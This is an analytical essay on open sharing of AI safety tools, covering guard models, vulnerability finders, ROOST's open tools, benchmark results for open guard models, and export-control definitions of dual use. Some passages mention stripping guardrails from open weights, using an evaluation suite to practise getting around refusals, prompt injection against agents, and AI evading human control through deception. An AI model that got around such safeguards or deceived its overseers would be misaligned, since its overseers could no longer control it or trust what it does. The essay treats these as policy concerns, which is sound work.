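# Dual-use and purely defensive AI tools, and the case for sharing safety tools openly

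## What dual use means and which safety tools are at issue

AI safety tools are the models, programs, data sets and methods that people build to prevent, detect or limit harm, including both harm caused by AI systems and other harm that AI can help stop. One proposal is to share openly, as common property, the tools that nobody can turn into a weapon, and to restrict the rest. That requires a way to identify dual-use tools, which people can use for both beneficial and harmful ends. Export law uses "dual-use" more narrowly, for items with both civilian and military uses.

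A developer deciding which defensive tools are safe to publish might consider a guard model and a vulnerability finder. A guard model is an AI model that labels another system's inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. A discussion forum might use one to block abusive messages. A vulnerability finder searches software for security flaws so that maintainers can fix them.

Developers have openly released both guard models and vulnerability finders, although guard models seem safer to share. A filter for abuse seems to offer an abuser nothing, while a program that finds unrepaired flaws seems to help an intruder about as much as it helps the maintainer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a guard model with open weights, meaning that anyone may download the model's trained parameters. Two months earlier, DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had released vulnerability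 finders publicly. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported the final of a contest in which seven teams' automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and patched 43 of them. DARPA (2024) required finalists to publish their systems under an open-source licence to compete and take prizes. The bank Capital One published its own finder in July 2026 (*Announcing VulnHunter*, 2026). OpenAI, however, offers its flaw-finding model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to security customers it has vetted, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

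So neither the kind of tool nor the label "dual use", which applies to kitchen knives as well as to GPT-6 Cyber, is enough to decide whether a tool should be shared openly.

### Purpose, capability and the effect of release

Much of the confusion about dual use comes from failing to distinguish what a tool was built for, what it can do, and what effect releasing it has.

Purpose is the easiest of these to establish and probably the least informative. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco, compares a system that its builder tunes for harm to a weapon, which is likely to cause harm in any context. It compares a general-purpose system to a hammer, which users can still misuse on purpose or through carelessness. The comparison helps to identify weapons but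 does not help much with defensive tools, because these all have respectable purposes. The most capable vulnerability finders also do not always start out as security tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders, as a general-purpose model whose strength in security follows directly from its general skill with code.

Safety tools can often do more than they were built for. A vulnerability finder has to find a flaw and then prove that it is real, usually by producing an input that triggers it. An attacker needs both steps too, so only the patch at the end is distinctively defensive. The guard model also has broader uses than it first appeared to. The user of gpt-oss-safeguard writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model applies it to whatever text the user supplies. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it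 to classify posts about cheating, or a review site could use it to screen out fake reviews. The same design would let a government write a policy about dissent.

The effect of releasing a tool depends on what people could already do without it. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. This baseline can change quickly. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use, which took him six hours. This single case suggests that publishing a modest vulnerability finder in late 2026 adds less to an attacker's options than publishing the same program would have a few years before, though it doesn't show that amateurs can now break any software they like. CISA, the US cybersecurity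 agency, wrote of older security tools that attackers will often obtain them even when nobody publishes them, in a passage that François and colleagues quote.

That reply becomes less convincing the more a tool outperforms those already freely available. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped its researchers write working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Outsiders have so far done little to verify this. If it is true, making the model free to download would let people do much more than they can with existing free tools.

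A non-dual-use tool is best understood as a defensive tool whose release gives an attacker little or nothing of value. Because this definition depends on the effect of release, a tool can change category when the alternatives improve, even if nobody alters the tool itself.

### The families of safety tool

A shared pool might include other kinds of safety tools besides guard models and vulnerability finders. Each kind has several components, and a developer can release some parts openly while keeping others closed.

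| Family | How it works | Parts that a developer can open |
|---|---|---|
| Guard models | A model reads a message or an answer and labels it as allowed or not allowed. | Weights, training examples, the written policy, the threshold at which a score leads to a block |
| Evaluation suites | A set of tasks with a scoring rule measures what a model can do or what it refuses to do. | Tasks, reference answers, scoring code, results |
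| Hazard data | A collection of dangerous content or knowledge supplies examples for training or testing safeguards. | The examples themselves, their labels, or only a description of them |
| Interpretability tools | Software analyses a model's internal activity to work out what the model represents and how it reaches an output. | Analysis code, trained components, the weights of the model under study |
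| Watermarks and provenance marks | A generator hides a detectable pattern in its output, or attaches a signed record of where a file came from. | The marking method, the detector, the secret keys |
| Formal verification | A program checks a mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. | The checker, the specification, the proofs |
| Vulnerability finders | A system analyses software, tries to trigger suspected flaws and sometimes drafts repairs. | Code, the weights of any model inside, the list of flaws found |
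| Incident exchanges | Organisations report failures and attacks to a shared register so that others can prepare. | The reporting format, summaries, full technical details |

The families differ in maturity. DARPA's finders exist as working code, and the agency promised to publish the contest's challenges and telemetry along with them. For interpretability, François and colleagues point to Gemma Scope, an open collection of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Incident exchange is still mostly an aspiration. Center for Data Innovation's *Enhancing International Collaboration To Improve Open-Source AI Safety and Security* (2024) called for consistent reporting protocols across countries and institutions.

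Even an evaluation suite that looks harmless can be misused. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests whether language models help with legitimate security work while refusing requests that would advance an attack. It also scores how much each answer reduces the remaining effort needed to cause harm. The paper describes misuse as unlikely but acknowledges that malicious actors could use the benchmark to study which requests models refuse, or to practise getting around those refusals.

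Guard models best show why the parts of a safety tool need separate treatment. In the older design, developers train a classifier on thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content. The classifier learns from the labels without seeing the policy used to assign them, so changing the policy means retraining it. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the policy as a separate document when it is used, so the weights can be public while the policy stays private. OpenAI did roughly this. Days after the release, Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) observed that the tools were open but the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems were not. OpenAI later published policies for protecting teenagers, and its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) noted that they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards.

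The parts of a safety tool that stay closed may be important. OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so some of the protective value lies in labelled data that isn't released with the weights.

Publishing a component of an AI system does not guarantee that people can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish availability (whether a component has been released) from access (whether somebody has the hardware, skill and documentation to use it). They estimate that the basic hardware for running DeepSeek v3, a large open-weight model, costs at least $256,000. Such costs keep out poorly funded defenders as well as poorly funded attackers, and it is not obvious which group they burden more.

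### Why nobody can recall a release

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can monitor use, suspend accounts or withdraw the service. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them to a private machine and run the model there. Deleting the download page or improving the next version does not change or remove the copies people already have. Solaiman and colleagues note that developers who keep components closed cite this loss of monitoring and of the power to revoke access. Similarly, correcting published data does not erase the original.

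Safeguards built into a model's weights do not reliably survive once the weights are public. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts thousands of variants of open-weight models with every guardrail deliberately removed. A developer who publishes the weights of a vulnerability finder that refuses to write exploits should therefore expect someone to make a version that doesn't refuse.

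Other parts are somewhat easier to fix after disclosure. A developer who has published a threshold can change it the next day, at least in systems they run. Replacing a leaked watermark key only partly solves the problem, because the new key protects future output but anyone with the old one can still forge or test marks made under it.

Permanence appeals to users of a defensive tool. ROOST, an organisation that develops open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the guard model, welcomed the model in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as part of an online safety commons that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". A small platform that builds its moderation on a local copy need not worry that the supplier will change the model or close the service. But permanence also makes a mistaken release more harmful, which seems to justify more care before publishing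 weights or data than before opening a service that the developer can later shut down.

### Public goods and commons

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Published safety methods and published model weights come close to this. The computing time needed to run the weights does not, because nobody else can use a processor during the hours one person is using it. A model that requires an account can serve many people at once, but its owner can exclude anyone.

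A commons is a resource that a community shares and maintains, with rules about who may do what. The classic examples are pastures and fisheries, which can be damaged by overuse. Software such as a guard model does not wear out with use, but it becomes outdated if nobody maintains it. Abusers change their language and new products bring new risks, yet every user has a reason to wait for somebody else to do the maintenance. François and colleagues report that developers' main complaints include the difficulty of keeping safety tools up to date and the duplication of tools that do not work with one another.

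Upkeep also takes skilled labour, which is scarce even when software is free. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important software, of which its staff had reviewed about 6,000. Running more copies of the flaw-finding tool would not have cleared that backlog, because staff still had to review the candidates.

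By this standard, a downloadable file is at most the raw material of a commons. ROOST set up a community where practitioners share evaluation results for gpt-oss-safeguard and ways of using it, and this provides some of the upkeep. On the rules, Hugging Face asked for governance beyond a single company, shared definitions of risk, and public registries of safeguards.

### Bostrom on openness about safety

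The idea that safety tools should be judged separately is about a decade old. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) argued that a developer can be open in some ways and closed in others. He thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations. He was more concerned that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race to build advanced AI more competitive.

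His concern was that rivals with the same algorithms would finish at about the same time. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead has time to add it, but one with rivals close behind may have to skip it or lose the lead to somebody less careful. A mechanism that makes the system slower presents the same choice.

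Sharing safety techniques need not have this effect, and in the 2017 journal version Bostrom gave two reasons to expect some benefit from outside participation. First, developers get frequent objective feedback about what their system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking can distort their judgements of safety more than their judgements of capability, and an outside view is more useful as a correction. Second, safety is a public good. Outsiders have less to gain than a firm's own staff from making its product more effective, so they may put a larger share of their effort into safety.

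Bostrom offered both reasons tentatively. Secrecy keeps outsiders from improving a system's performance as well as its safety, so the effects seem at first to cancel out. But outsiders may prefer to work on performance because it is more fun or shows off their skill. An unusually conscientious group might also weaken its focus by letting others in, though he added that most groups will believe they are unusually conscientious whether or not they are.

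He concluded that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it does not bring too much openness of other kinds with it. He wanted outside researchers to contribute where this was possible without disclosing too much sensitive information. The condition matters a great deal because a method for controlling a model may reveal how the model works. A vulnerability finder is itself a capability, so it is doubtful whether his conclusion covers it at all. His argument also concerns developers racing one another, not attackers who read a published safeguard in order to defeat it.

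Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, replied within months that technical information needs to be sorted into finer categories. She judged papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from them, and she suggested publishing the code that specifies a system's objective but not the code that pursues it. Sorting by parts also works well for safety tools, but her ranking does not always hold, because hazard data can be the most dangerous part of a release.

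## Why defensive tools might be shared, and what is shared now

The case for an open safety commons, a pool of safety tools that anyone may use, inspect and change, rests on several claims. Developers build too few safety tools because much of the benefit goes to other people. Small developers cannot afford to build their own. Outsiders find faults that the makers miss, and results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same tools. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

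### Underprovision and underuse

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard argument from economics. A company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but gets only some of the benefits, so it has a reason to spend too little and hope that somebody else will pay. Suppose an abuse filter costs $1 million to build and would save each of ten platforms $300,000. The platforms would save $3 million in total, but none of them would build the filter alone.

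The argument assumes that the builder cannot charge other users and that no single user gains enough to build the tool anyway. Neither is always true, since some firms sell moderation as a service and large platforms sometimes gain enough to build their own tools. Discord, a chat platform, used Smyte, a company that scanned content for abuse. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025). Discord then had to build its own tools. Its chief legal officer told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and other companies had already built what Discord needed but had kept it private.

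Discord's problem was that existing tools were underused. Several companies owned such tools and could have shared them at little cost. Open release is a good remedy for underuse, but it does much less to get new tools built, because somebody still has to pay for them. It could even discourage their development. Blomquist and colleagues worry that companies will invest less in safety research if others expect them to give away the results. The argument for sharing therefore seems strongest for tools that a firm has already built for its own needs.

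The benefit of sharing also depends on how individual contributions combine. One breakthrough in formal verification can serve everybody, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the problem and publish the answer. With basic monitoring, the least protected platform can put everyone else at risk, because abusers blocked on one platform can move to another with a worse filter. Free monitoring tools therefore help only if the worst-equipped platforms adopt them.

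### Whether small developers need shared tools

Small developers benefit from a shared tool only if it costs them less, running costs included, than building or buying one. Juliet Shen, head of product at ROOST, a non-profit that develops open safety tools, told Platformer that most of the engineers and product managers ROOST interviewed were frustrated at having to build crucial safety tools from scratch at every company. François, ROOST's president, reports in *ROOST in Review* (2025) that practitioners repeatedly described small and mid-sized teams as overloaded.

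Figures for savings are scarcer. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports an unnamed adopter's estimate that its annual spending on safety tools fell by about 95% after it moved to ROOST's free content review system. This estimate comes from a single company and was published by the supplier. The company also serves tens of millions of users, so it is not the kind of small developer the argument is about.

Running costs vary a great deal between tools. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight guard model, fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, TechInformed reports, but the time and computing power it uses can make it impractical to run on all content. Downloading a tool is also not enough, because setting it up takes skill. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a child-safety hackathon where companies sent senior engineers to help others test and integrate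 tools, including gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Outside inspection and comparable results

Outsiders can improve a safety tool if they have enough access to find its faults and someone fixes what they report. Open weights help with access. François and colleagues point out that some standard measures of a classifier require its probability scores, which several closed services do not return. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Taiwanese usage, compares it only with open-weight models so that readers can reproduce the results.

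But a guard model's weights are not enough to show why it fails. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data for a range of downloadable guard models. It gives only "In-house Data" for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and for gpt-oss-safeguard, whereas for an NVIDIA guard it names a data set of 514,617 examples. Outsiders can show that one of the first two models misses a kind of abuse, but they cannot check whether its training data lacked examples of that abuse.

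Sharing a tool openly lets people inspect it but doesn't guarantee that anyone will, and somebody may still have to pay them to do it. Platformer cites OpenSSL, a free program for encrypting internet traffic, as a precedent for shared safety tools. Yet Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, was in OpenSSL's public code for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014.

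The claim about comparable results addresses a real problem, since published scores for guard models can be hard to compare. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares its guard with rivals, but takes the scores for Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard from the Qwen team's own tests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates its model's average using whichever mode did best on each benchmark, although users have to choose a mode in advance. gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025) tested it with a policy written by the AprielGuard team, and the score partly reflects how well they wrote it.

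Shared evaluation platforms deal with part of this. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. A test in Inspect has a data set, a "solver" that sets out how the model works through each item, and a "scorer" that grades the answer. Inspect logs every run, and anyone with the same files can repeat the test on another model. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, moved its testing from Vivaria, a platform it had built, to Inspect. Moonshot, which Singapore's AI Verify Foundation also released in 2024, combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with hostile prompts to find its weaknesses.

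A common platform makes a test repeatable, but a badly designed test gives the same misleading result each time. Many tests now use one AI model to grade another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found this promising as a baseline but concluded that people still have to check the grading, especially where the harm is subtle.

### Differential technology development

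Another argument for sharing defensive tools concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He doubted that people could permanently prevent a dangerous technology from being developed, but thought they might be able to slow it down and speed up the technologies that protect against it.

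In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for research funders and regulators. They describe three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Safety technologies make a risky technology less risky, defensive technologies limit the damage it can do, and substitutes provide similar benefits at lower risk, as low-emission energy sources do. The principle is useful only if people can foresee roughly what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that both are sometimes possible, even late in a harmful technology's spread.

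Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his position "d/acc", in response to "e/acc", a movement that wants technology in general to advance as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin argued that societies tend to be freer and more peaceful where defence is easier than attack, and he wanted defences that do not depend on a central authority, since whoever controls it could abuse it. Open tools suit that aim because users can run them without anyone's permission. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he called for better funding of open defensive projects. He also accepted that building defences might be too slow if very powerful AI came within a few years, and discussed legal liability and a temporary worldwide cut in available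 computing power as further measures.

The case for sharing defensive tools first can be explained with two dates: A, when attackers gain some capability, and D, when the matching defence is in general use. If D is later than A, people are exposed for D − A, and otherwise they are not exposed. Suppose A is 2028 and D is 2031, so people are exposed for three years. A free release that sped up adoption by two years would cut this to one. But if the same release taught attackers enough to bring A forward to 2026, the exposure would again last three years and would start two years earlier.

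So differential development supports sharing a tool when the release helps defenders more than it helps attackers. It gives no general reason to publish everything with a defensive purpose. It also makes adoption crucial, since publishing a defence that nobody uses does not change D.

### The Columbia Convening and ROOST

The most detailed attempt to list which open tools were missing came from the Columbia Convening on openness and safety, held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part, after working groups had spent six weeks preparing. François and colleagues report finding few benchmarks for languages other than English or for systems that handle images and sound. They also found that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, had weak defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent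 reads. Builders of open image data sets lacked the tools and expertise to filter out child sexual abuse material. People harmed by AI systems had few ways to influence the design of safeguards.

These gaps most affect developers who use open models. Rented access to a closed model usually includes some content filters, but a company that downloads an open model has to assemble its own.

ROOST grew out of the same circle. Mozilla, which co-hosted the meeting, had given a small grant for the Columbia University research that became ROOST, according to Surman and Bdeir's *ROOST*. The organisation launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) names Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among its founding partners, along with several foundations. They and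 other donors had provided more than $27 million for its first four years, or a little under $7 million a year. That would pay for a modest engineering team, which has to serve platforms worldwide.

ROOST's tools deal mainly with harm on online platforms. Osprey, which Discord donated, lets a safety team write rules that run automatically on activity across a platform, and then investigate the patterns that emerge. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*, from early 2026, reports that Osprey handles more than 50 million events a day at platforms such as Bluesky, and that Discord and Matrix use it too. Coop, which ROOST acquired from the company Cove, sends flagged content to human reviewers, records their decisions and files reports of child sexual abuse material with the US clearinghouse for them. ROOST released version 1.0 of Coop in June 2026. ROOST also helps to maintain Hasher-Matcher-Actioner,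 a tool from Meta that compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal content.

By late 2026 the guard models and classifiers in ROOST's collection included systems from OpenAI, Roblox, Mistral, Musubi and Zentropi, as well as a suicide-prevention guard from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. ROOST was still planning a common format that would let users swap one model for another. It said that detecting new abuse images, which no fingerprint list contains, was an urgent need.

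ROOST leaves the rules to its users, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-safeguard. Hugging Face's complaint that OpenAI released the model openly but not its own policies and examples therefore also applies to shared safety tools more widely. A large platform with a legal department can write a policy for the model to apply, but a two-person company may need a ready-made policy more than it needs the model.

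gpt-oss-safeguard remains one of the more substantial donations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* traces it to Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses to apply safety policies in its own products. OpenAI also considered whether people could misuse the model as an ordinary chatbot. In its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) it explains that it added no biological or cybersecurity data to the gpt-oss models on which it built the guard, and concludes that its earlier worst-case estimates for those models still apply. That is an argument from marginal risk, and a reasonable one, since anybody could already download the underlying models.

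### Free riding, upkeep and malicious contributions

A company can use Osprey for years without contributing code or money. This free riding protects one more platform and takes nothing from the others. It does harm only if it leaves nobody to maintain the tool.

Platformer reported that ROOST's partners agreed to use its tools and contribute code back, and that Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among them at launch. Membership may matter less than it seems, since Meta had already published Hasher-Matcher-Actioner. Contributing also serves a company's own interests, because it has to refit any improvements it keeps private whenever the shared version changes. Discord now runs the version of Osprey that outside contributors helped improve, and says this version has streamlined its investigations. Discord is only one company, and a founding partner, so its example doesn't show that most users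 will do the same, but it does show that a company can benefit from giving a tool away.

Maintenance can lapse even when everyone means well. François lists reviving "orphaned but critical projects" among ROOST's achievements in 2025, which suggests that abandonment is common enough to need an organisation to handle it. Even the flagship tools need steady work. ROOST's plans for late 2026 included fixing memory leaks in Coop, and some advanced features depended on continued funding. Anyone may take over an abandoned open tool, whereas Smyte's customers had half an hour's notice and no access to the code. But that advantage is of limited use to a platform that adopted the tool because it had no engineers to spare.

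Open projects also accept code from strangers. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression program that many Linux systems use. A contributor had inserted it after spending more than two years earning the trust of the program's overstretched maintainer. An attacker could try the same with a safety tool, perhaps by adding a rule to ignore certain accounts. Defenders of open source can fairly reply that Freund was able to trace the backdoor because he could examine the software, and that a supplier of closed software may have a malicious employee whose work customers can't check.

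That reply is weaker for guard models, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a reviewer reads code to see whether it will let through any message that contains a secret phrase. Users have to rely more on knowing who trained the model and on what data, which is another reason undisclosed training data matters.

### How well open guard models work

False confidence is perhaps the most serious practical objection. A platform that installs a free filter may cut back on human review, or tell its users that they are safe, even though the filter misses much of what it should catch. Whether this is a real danger depends on how well the filters work, which outside testers have begun to measure.

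*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) tested eight guard models in English and ten African languages. The tests were based on questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question. Two other models then wrote conversations in which an AI assistant either followed the rules or broke them, and the guard models had to tell which. The researchers translated the material by machine and discarded poor translations, which left 2,307 test items in the African languages.

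The table gives some of their results as F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged conversations that broke the policy with the share of violations the guard caught. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
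| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters (general model) | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |

The test favored guard models that take a written policy, because it used custom rules that Llama Guard 3 and similar models were not built to apply. But gpt-oss-safeguard also lost accuracy outside English. The larger version fell to 52 when the policy was in an African language too, so a platform that paid to run it would have got a worse filter than the smaller version. OpenAI's own language tests could not have revealed this because they covered chat, not classification.

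The last row shows that the general model on which OpenAI built the smaller guard scored within about three points of the guard in every condition. That model was already free, so on this test, at least, the release added only a little to what defenders could already do. However, the conversations came from AI models rather than real users, and the result might differ for messages that people write to avoid a filter.

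Developers' claims about language coverage need similar caution. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that developers claim one guard model covers 17 languages and another covers 119, with training data that relies heavily on machine translation from English. A guard trained on translated examples may recognise translated English abuse but miss local insults and threats.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) separates the two kinds of error that an F1 score combines. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless items but missed 50.2% of harmful ones. WildGuard, another open guard, missed 10.9% of harmful items but raised false alarms on 13.1% of harmless ones. These figures are averages over several benchmarks, and some guards were trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them, which may have lowered their error rates.

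Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and the same rates apply. ShieldGemma would flag about 426 messages and catch 50 of the harmful ones. WildGuard would catch 89 but flag nearly 1,400. A small team might well prefer ShieldGemma because it leaves fewer messages to review. The team would see every false alarm but would learn of the 50 missed messages only if somebody complained.

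Both tests show that openness makes this kind of error easier to measure, but a platform may still rely on the tool without measuring the error first. A platform would be sensible to test the guard on a sample of its own messages, in the languages its users write, including some messages the guard let through. Few platforms can do this themselves for child sexual abuse material, because the law restricts who may hold the images. In November 2026, ROOST announced a study under Rebecca Portnoff to measure where detection tools for this material fall short and to produce a practical guide to evaluating them.

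## How a tool is judged to be weaponisable or defensive

An open commons needs a rule for deciding which tools belong in it. Developers could borrow one of the several definitions of dual use in laws and official policies. However, officials wrote these for different purposes, and an ordinary safety tool can count as dual-use under one definition but not another.

### Definitions in law and policy

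*Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, uses the export-law definition of dual-use, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses. The definition comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls. Members agree on lists of goods and software, and each government requires exporters to get a licence for them under its own law. The definition can include tools that only protect people. The United States classed encryption software as a munition until 1996, when it moved most commercial encryption to the dual-use category, although the way encryption worked had not changed.

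Life-science policy is concerned with benefit and harm, whether or not the military is involved. CFG cites a US regulation on pathogen research that covers work that could affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. Almost any research on infectious disease could fit that description, so US officials also defined a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". Their 2012 policy required extra review only for work that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and might have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily.

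Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined dual use by what an AI model can do. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from an agency of the US Commerce Department, sets out the definition. A "dual-use foundation model" was a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

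- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, which was sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards. The size threshold was less sensible. NTIA acknowledged that the order didn't cover models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although some were highly capable, and that biological design tools were only beginning to reach that size.

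The definitions disagree most about guard models.

| Definition | Guard model | Vulnerability finder |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military use | Only loosely, in that an army could use one to screen messages | Yes, since armed forces attack and defend software too |
| Beneficial and harmful use | Yes, since a censor could use one | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | Probably not, since labelling text is not a dangerous task of the listed kind | Yes, if it runs on a large model that can exploit the flaws it finds |

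### What the law does about published tools

Export controls largely stop applying once a tool is public. The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover software that a developer has published without restricting further distribution, apart from some encryption software. CFG notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation also exclude software that is "generally available to the public". A developer may therefore need a licence to sell a vulnerability finder to one foreign customer, but generally does not need one to release the same program to everyone.

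Export law exempts publicly released tools because a government can hardly license the export of something that anybody can download. But the exemption makes export law a poor guide for a commons, because public release is the one form that nobody can reverse.

Governments have treated open weights in a similar way. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. The EU's AI Act regulates models placed on the European market and, as CFG points out, does not use the term "dual-use" for them. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers who release such models under a free licence with public weights can skip some of the documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public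 summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Most guard models are far too small to reach that threshold. Under rules like these, it is mostly the developer who decides whether to publish a safety tool.

### How controls on intrusion software caught defenders

The best-documented attempt to define a digital weapon by its technical features began with a humanitarian aim. The Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded in 2013 by negotiating the addition of "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar lists (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

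The definition limited intrusion software to software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program would carry out instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

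Bratus, Capelis and colleagues argued that the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software covered ordinary defensive work (*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, 2014). Software engineers commonly alter a program's normal execution path, and antivirus programs and remote management tools both do this. Microsoft's Detours library exists to intercept and change what other programs do, and engineers use it to monitor software and to apply security patches while the software runs. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, also installed itself by modifying the operating system. Bratus and colleagues concluded that the definition confused a technique with one of its possible uses.

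Leaving malware samples uncontrolled did not help much either, because the rules still controlled programs that generate exploits automatically. Researchers increasingly worked with these programs, since a working exploit shows which flaws most urgently need repair. Many AI vulnerability finders now generate exploits too, so the problem is more relevant to safety tools than it was in 2014.

According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, officials who helped draft the controls said they had never meant to cover legitimate research tools. Just Security described how hard it is to write a rule that covers FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, without also covering programs that update themselves.

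The US tried to adopt the controls with Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a proposed rule that went further than the Wassenaar text. Hinck reports that it would have required licences to export commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own systems and find weaknesses. It might also have required one whenever a researcher sent an exploit abroad or shared it with a foreign national. Security companies and researchers objected in such numbers that the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. In 2016 the US failed to persuade the other members to narrow the controls, but in December 2017 they agreed to several changes:

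- The controls on software that operates or communicates with intrusion software now covered only software specially designed for "command and control" of it.
- Software that carries out updates with the permission of a system's owner or operator became exempt.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents.

Hinck thought these changes answered some of the researchers' concerns, but doubted that they protected legitimate security tools used for other purposes. The US adopted a version of the controls in October 2021. Mayer Brown's *BIS Announces New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) says the US controls cover items specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software. An exception in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) allows exports to most destinations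 without an individual licence. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

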